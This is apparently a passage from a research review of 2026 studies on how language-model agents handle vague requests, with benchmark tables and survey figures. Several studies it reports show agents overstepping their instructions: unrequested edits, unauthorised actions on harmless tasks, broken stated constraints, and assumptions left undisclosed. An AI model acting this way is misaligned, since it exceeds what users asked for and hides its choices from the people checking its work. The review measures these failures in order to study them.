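Suppose that a builder makes no other errors. Over the 24 underspecified instructions, it would earn 80 points by never asking, 120 by always asking, and 180 by asking only Lisa. None of the models came close to asking only Lisa:

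| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, whoever the speaker was. Claude asked Lisa one more question on average, but the figures in the table are consistent with only four sessions per model, so this difference could easily be chance. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about almost every underspecified instruction. How often a model asks therefore depends on the penalty as well as on its uncertainty.

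The human data come from an earlier experiment in which people could type questions but received no answers and were not penalized for asking. Half of them never asked. The other 40 asked questions on 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. Bila and colleagues interpret this difference as a sensitivity to the speaker that the models lacked when they had to act. The direction of the difference supports their interpretation, but the rates are not comparable with the models' because the incentives were different.

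### Websites built from vague requests

An agent building a website has many chances to go wrong without the user noticing. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 101 website specifications in the style of four simulated users: one who said very little, one who rambled, one who described feelings instead of features, and one who contradicted themselves. At each step the agent could ask the user a question, write code, inspect the site or submit it. DeepSeek V3.2 played the user and answered only what the agent asked.

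The nine models were Qwen3.6-Plus, two Qwen3.5 models, Kimi K2.5, two Gemma 4 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8 percent of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. It asked 0.01 questions per website, or about four across all 404 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, at 0.94 per website, but met only 29.4 percent of the requirements.

Missing information did more harm than irrelevant information. Across the nine models, agents met an average of 44 percent of the requirements for the user who rambled and 23 percent for the user who said little. Some of the unmet requirements were due to limited coding skill, since even the rambling user's request contained the main requirements. Wang and colleagues also gave two of the models the complete specifications, which comes close to a known-goal condition, and both did better. Questions, coding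 and inspection all counted toward a limit of 15 to 25 steps, so an agent that asked more questions had fewer steps left for building.

### Changes and corrections that the agent misses

A person who switches cups keeps steering, which gives the arm evidence of the change, but a person who changes their mind about a request may say nothing. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, using simulated users who began with a flawed request, had limited patience, and sometimes changed their goal without announcing it. A question from the agent could prompt the change, as when a shop assistant asks about colour and the customer realises that they want a different one.

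Each question used up some patience, and proposing a wrong solution used up more. Once the patience ran out, the agent had to act on what it knew. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model, agents succeeded this often:

| Setting | Never asks | Simple instruction to ask | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
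| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Asking helped most in customer service, where agents change orders and bookings. In retail, the success rate after a change of goal rose from 33 percent without questions to 56 percent with the simple instruction to ask. Agents sometimes succeeded without understanding the user. In online shopping, agents given the simple instruction drew out the whole hidden goal and succeeded in 19 percent of conversations. In another 31 percent, they succeeded without drawing out the whole goal.

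Zhang and colleagues also counted failures that matched the user's old goal. These made up 9.7 percent of online shopping conversations without questions and 4.4 percent of those using a method that keeps a graph of its beliefs. But that method had the lowest success rate, 45.6 percent, so it mostly failed in other ways.

One study examined 16,596 sessions of real use on a deployed agent platform over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7 percent showed some mismatch between what the person asked for and what they wanted. These sessions took more tool calls and received lower ratings. Such mismatches were common on this platform, but the agent may have recovered from some of them, so the study doesn't show how often it acted on a wrong reading.

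Even an explicit correction may not fully undo a wrong reading. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on scripted dialogues about writing, planning and coding, and found that presenting the same information in a different order changed how often the models succeeded. Pro succeeded in 50.0 percent of trials when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 percent. Under the standard update, by contrast, the order of the evidence does not affect a robot's final belief.

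The final answers often contained residue from the reading the model had abandoned. If the user explained that a memo was for engineers investigating a failure, for example, the model might add the causes but keep the upbeat tone it had chosen for a board meeting. Coding had about twice as much residue as writing, probably because an early assumption about a program's structure affects everything built on it. Telling the model to discard its earlier interpretation reduced the residue. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a general recency effect may explain some of the difference in success.

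This failure has no close equivalent in the robot experiments. A robot arm that has moved toward the wrong cup can move back, losing only time, whereas an agent that patches its first draft keeps building on its misreading of the request.

### Settling for a partial match

An agent can also read part of a request correctly and act before it has the rest. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines two failures of this kind. In a "premature partial-match commit," the user confirms one of several items and the agent takes an action that it cannot repeat or undo, without checking the others. For example, if a shop allows only one change per order, changing the laptop may make it impossible to change the watch. In "incomplete option enumeration," the agent takes the first option that fits, such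 as the first suitable flight, without looking at the alternatives.

The researchers found these failures by evolving simulated users who were difficult to work with but still left the task possible. Some revealed their needs one at a time, and others answered only part of each question. Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. The models were GPT-5.4, GLM-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3, Qwen3.7-Plus and Muse Glimmer. Because the search favoured users who caused failures, the drop doesn't show how agents would perform with typical people.

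In one case, the user wanted a function that describes the weather from temperature and wind speed. GPT-5.4 asked about the units, the cut-off values and the style of the phrases in a single message. The user replied that they didn't know the units and just wanted a simple phrase. The agent made up the cut-offs, and its function returned "freezing with a light breeze" where the user wanted "cold and gentle." When the simulated user was more forthcoming, the agent got the cut-offs by asking, and a second question would probably have got them here too.

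Xie and colleagues described such failures by comparing 139 pairs of GPT-5.4 runs, where each pair had one success and one failure on the same task. Users who revealed their requests gradually often led the agent to overlook options. Human annotators also checked 150 failures and found that the simulated user had kept the task valid in 148 of them. They identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143, so few of these failures came from impossible requests.

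*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier taxonomy of agent failures, gives some idea of how many come from misreading the user. Human annotators identified the mistake from which the agent never recovered in each of 170 failed runs. In retail tasks with simulated customers, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed 39 times in 115. In six of these failures it had misread the customer's goal or constraints, and in 13 it lacked information it needed. Across all 170 runs, which came from several kinds of agent, such misreadings caused about 8 percent of failures and missing information about 12 percent. Misread tool outputs were a more common cause. Misreadings of the user would make up a larger share of failures in agents that make fewer technical errors.

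### Agents from the autumn of 2026

Several of these tests used models that have since been replaced. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) still describes language models as tending to pick one possible reading where a person would ask, but the studies it cites as support are from 2023 to 2025. Tests from October are better evidence about current agents.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested web browser agents running on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 simulated 44 users of different ages, expertise and income, and reworded 74 tasks as those users would put them. On average, agents met 68.9 percent of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1 percent with the reworded ones. Each model's score fell by 28 to 45 percent.

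The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and 24 percent of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. In 59.9 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user said but got a requirement wrong, so unasked questions do not explain most of the loss. In another 11.2 percent, the agent stopped because the user asked it to, and the scoring program counted this as a failure.

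Neither seeing the user's profile nor having to ask a question was enough for GPT-6 Astra to recover the loss. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) seems to disagree. It reports that agents writing database queries stop asking questions before they have resolved the ambiguity, and that forcing them to continue recovers a good deal of performance, though each extra question helps less. Both results can be right if it matters how many questions agents ask and what they ask about. In the database test, agents had to ask up to ten questions about a query, and a few definitions may be enough to settle what a query means. One compulsory question about a long web task can easily miss the requirement that the user forgot.

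*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and context. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. This drop includes agents that stopped to ask a question and got no answer, so it overstates how often agents acted on a wrong reading.

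In this comparison, how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models. This complicates the finding that each model has its own stable timing, because Dai and colleagues varied the task and the model but not the harness. The same model may start work after one turn in one product and ask first in another.

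## Unrequested actions and hidden assumptions in language-model agents

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that a program's invoice list leaves out the last invoice and asks for a fix. The cause is a one-character mistake in a loop. An agent might misread the request as being about invoices from the last day of the month, and change how the program handles dates. An agent that understands the complaint can still go wrong. It might correct the loop and then rewrite the nearby function that adds up the totals. Or it might notice that nobody has said whether the list should include cancelled invoices, exclude them, and report only that it has fixed the bug.

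Rewriting the totals is an unrequested action, because the agent did what the developer wanted and then did more. The agent made a hidden assumption when it left out cancelled invoices, filling a gap in the request without mentioning it. If the assumption is wrong, the developer has no reason to look for it and may discover it only when the accounts don't balance.

A wrong assumption is an inference error, but the rewritten function is harder to classify. If the developer's goal includes leaving the rest of the program alone, the agent has misunderstood part of the goal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks that they could complete without exceeding their instructions. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took unrequested actions in none of the runs whose prompt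 stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 percent of runs when the researchers removed that statement. At least some unrequested actions therefore come from wrong guesses about where the task ends.

### How much extra agents do

Agents vary widely in how much they change to fix the same bug. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave 20 models a function with a one-line mistake. Among the models whose five attempts all passed the tests, the median fix ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines.

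Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, checked which changes in a fix the task needed, because even a long fix may contain nothing superfluous. They took 7,660 successful fixes by 18 models, removed each block of changed lines in turn, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Most of the extra edits were tests (61 percent) or documentation (13 percent), and 21 percent were code. On a second set of larger tasks, code made up 58 percent of the extra edits.

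On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench fix were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in the developers' own fixes. A stricter check, which also compared the program's behavior with and without each block, reversed this order, so it is unclear whether agents or people add more unneeded code. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89 percent changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on inputs that the tests did not cover.

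These studies included no questions about whether people minded the extra changes. A developer might welcome another test and resent the rewritten totals function, though both count as extra edits.

An agent can also act when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue as the user. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the second-highest rate among the three tested. Serious overreach was uncommon. On a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 across all scenarios.

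*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher figure, with agents taking unauthorised actions in 19.5 percent of harmless tasks, but its scenarios were designed to provoke such actions. Neither result shows how often agents do this in ordinary work.

### Research agents that do not mention the gap

A wrong assumption can go unnoticed in a written report, whereas in a program it may eventually cause a failure. In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with deep research agents, which run many searches and write long answers with citations.

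In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers used a language-model agent for two weeks and rephrased each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of the first questions in those cases, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37 percent lacked a precise term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer.

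The research team then had a language model remove these kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, both one kind at a time and all together, and checked the results by hand. For example, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers." They gave the full and reduced questions to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools, and another model graded every answer against the full question.

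Removing all the details lowered scores on the ResearchQA benchmark by 60 to 65 percent. DR Tulu's average, for instance, fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing only the preferences usually lowered scores much less. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as before. A user who checked the references would therefore have found little wrong, even when the report answered a different question.

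One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after tonsil removal. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's answer shifted toward people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

When all the details were missing, the first and last searches also differed more in meaning for all three agents. This measure compares an agent's searches with each other, so it does not show how far they strayed from what the user wanted. The sources of the search terms are more informative. Fewer terms came from the user's question, and for most agents more had no source in the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. The agents probably filled the gaps from their training.

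They seldom mentioned this. The table gives the share of runs on fully reduced questions in which the agent gave no sign that anything was missing:

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2% | 86.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 74.3% | 73.1% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 92.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13 to 18 percent of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2 percent. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and continued.

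The agents could not have known which detail the researchers had deleted, so the low scores alone don't show that they were careless. It is fairer to criticize them for not stating their assumptions, though this was sometimes harmless. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a request about an eczema drug, the answer still got full marks because it discussed such cases anyway.

In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents noticed a gap mainly when it was serious. The study had no user to read and correct the assumptions, so it could not measure the main benefit of stating them. Nobody answered GPT-5.4's questions either, which probably lowered its scores.

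### What people object to

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 real sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, people interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent.

Only 59 percent of the code that the coding agents in the logs wrote ended up in the version the developer saved. People deleted another 30 percent, and the agents overwrote 8 percent. People may delete code because it does something they didn't want or because they were only trying out an idea. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that the method of collecting logs favours successful sessions, so the average developer may reject more code.

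Jeong, Lee and colleagues (September 2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, used a language model to propose reasons why people ended their conversations in 16,077 public logs, and two researchers merged these reasons into a short list. The list distinguishes misinterpretation, where the answer is off target, from expectation mismatch, where the answer is plausible but does not fit the user's way of working, and from unsolicited action. In the invoice example, changing the date handling would be a misinterpretation, fixing the loop in a style that the project avoids would be an expectation mismatch, and rewriting the totals would be an unsolicited action. Hidden assumptions have no category of their own, perhaps because a user who ends a conversation over one has already discovered it and sees the answer as wrong.

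The taxonomy gives no frequencies, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted similar categories in 20,574 real sessions recorded up to April 2026. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and people checked samples of the model's work. Some of the sessions came from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data, so the two studies' data overlap.

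Two other sources record why people step in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, with Claude itself sorting them by reason. The table matches their categories as closely as they allow:

| Source and unit | Wrong goal | Disliked method | Unwanted extra help |
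|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, share of developers | Misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction: 65% | Wrong or overcomplicated approach: 54% | Changed more than requested: 51% |
| Tang and colleagues, share of episodes | Misread intent: 27% | Broke a stated constraint: 38% | Went beyond the request: 10% |
| Anthropic, share of interruptions | Needed technical context or correction: 32% | Slow, hanging or excessive: 17% | User had enough help or wanted to take the next step: 14% |

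The percentages are not comparable across rows. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study gave excess changes as a reason for stepping in, but the figure counts someone who steps in for that reason once a month the same as someone who does so every day. Anthropic's 32 percent includes people who supplied a missing technical fact to an agent that had the right goal. Its 14 percent includes people who were satisfied with the help so far and wanted to test the result themselves. Even so, wrong goals do not explain most of the objections in any of the three rows.

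Tang and colleagues' figure for going beyond the request is probably also too low because they counted some of these cases as broken constraints. In one, a developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent produced a full migration workflow. In 74 percent of the episodes with a broken constraint, the agent had failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Better guesses about unspoken wishes would not prevent these failures, since the developer had already said what they wanted. They also limit what the scope-statement experiment can show, because real agents do not always respect stated limits.

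Many episodes categorized as misread intent involved assumptions that turned out wrong. In 44 percent of the episodes in this category, the developer had left out something important. For example, an agent asked to add pagination built an endlessly scrolling page instead of separate numbered pages. Such cases make up about 12 percent of all episodes, slightly more than the share in which agents went beyond the request. Some of these agents may have mentioned their choice, in which case the assumption wasn't hidden. But the logs don't show hidden assumptions that nobody noticed or problems that developers fixed without complaining.

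In the survey, 51 percent of developers said they sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

### Plans, stated assumptions, previews and undo

None of these studies compared users given a plan, a preview or an undo button with users given none. The evidence on remedies is therefore indirect and comes mostly from coding, where changes are easier to undo than in many other jobs.

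Showing a plan before starting can help the developer correct the agent's guess about the request. If the plan says that the agent will correct the loop and rewrite the totals function, the developer can delete the second step before the agent does any work. However, a plan cannot expose an assumption that it leaves out. In the survey, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The figure was 66 percent among those who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding and 40 percent among the others. These figures show demand for such a pause but do not measure whether it works.

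When an assistant states an assumption and carries on, its first guess is no different, but a wrong guess is easier to correct. The developer can learn from one sentence that the list omits cancelled invoices, and their reply can improve the next attempt.

A preview shows what an action will change before it happens. It also limits the harm from a wrong guess, and it can help the user catch the rewritten totals function even when the agent has understood the bug correctly. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without a close look. But this may be because cautious people both inspect diffs and look closely at risky actions. Wu and colleagues leave the idea that previews lead to better decisions as a hypothesis for future studies.

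Like a small α for a robot arm, undo reduces the harm from a wrong guess without making the guess more accurate. It seems to suit unrequested actions especially well. In the episodes where Tang and colleagues could see how the problem ended, developers took over the work themselves in 5.5 percent overall, but in 13.3 percent when the agent had gone beyond the request. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than describing what to reverse. However, the difference may rest on only about 20 cases, because the logs show an ending for fewer than one episode in ten.

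Most mistakes in these records were reversible. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, and Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But in 90 percent of the episodes the developer lost effort and trust, and undoing the changes does not recover the time spent finding the problem. The misreading also stays in the conversation after the files are restored and can affect the next attempt, as Lin and colleagues found when users corrected a model's first interpretation.

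Software could remove unneeded changes before the developer sees them. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own fixes, the agents found 36 percent of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they flagged was needed. Automatic removal, guided by the tests the agent could see, removed 67 percent of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11 percent of the trimmed fixes no longer solved the task. No users took part in either experiment.

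### What checking costs

The main objection to plans and previews is that people have to read them. As with asking a question, a check is worthwhile if its expected saving exceeds its cost, c. The saving, W, now counts only if the agent is about to do something unwanted (probability q) and the person notices (probability d):

q × d × W > c

Suppose the agent goes wrong one time in ten, a careful reader catches nine mistakes in ten, and each catch saves 30 minutes. A check then saves time on average if it takes less than 2.7 minutes. If the reader has grown tired of checks and catches only three mistakes in ten, the limit falls to 54 seconds. If easy undo reduces the saving per catch to 5 minutes, the limit is 27 seconds even for a careful reader. Easy undo therefore makes checks less useful, and a team that adds it may be able to drop some of its approval requests.

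In the survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 percent of even those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Most developers (83 percent) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 percent found at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

Experienced users seem to check less beforehand and interrupt more. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. People who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up, so experience may not explain the whole change. Interrupting also works only if the person is watching and the unwanted action lasts long enough to be stopped.

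Researchers also disagree about how often agents already ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The difference may be partly due to their samples, since Baumann and colleagues studied developers on public projects who had chosen to share their logs, while Anthropic drew on all interactive use of Claude Code.

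Tests with simulated users probably understate the burden that questions place on users. Jeong and colleagues note that language models playing users tend to cooperate until the task is finished, while real people get confused, lose trust and leave. Xie and colleagues made simulated users harder to work with and found that the agents' performance depends on this cooperation.

By the rule above, checks belong where a mistake would do serious damage. Most developers in the survey agreed, with 65 percent wanting the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did.
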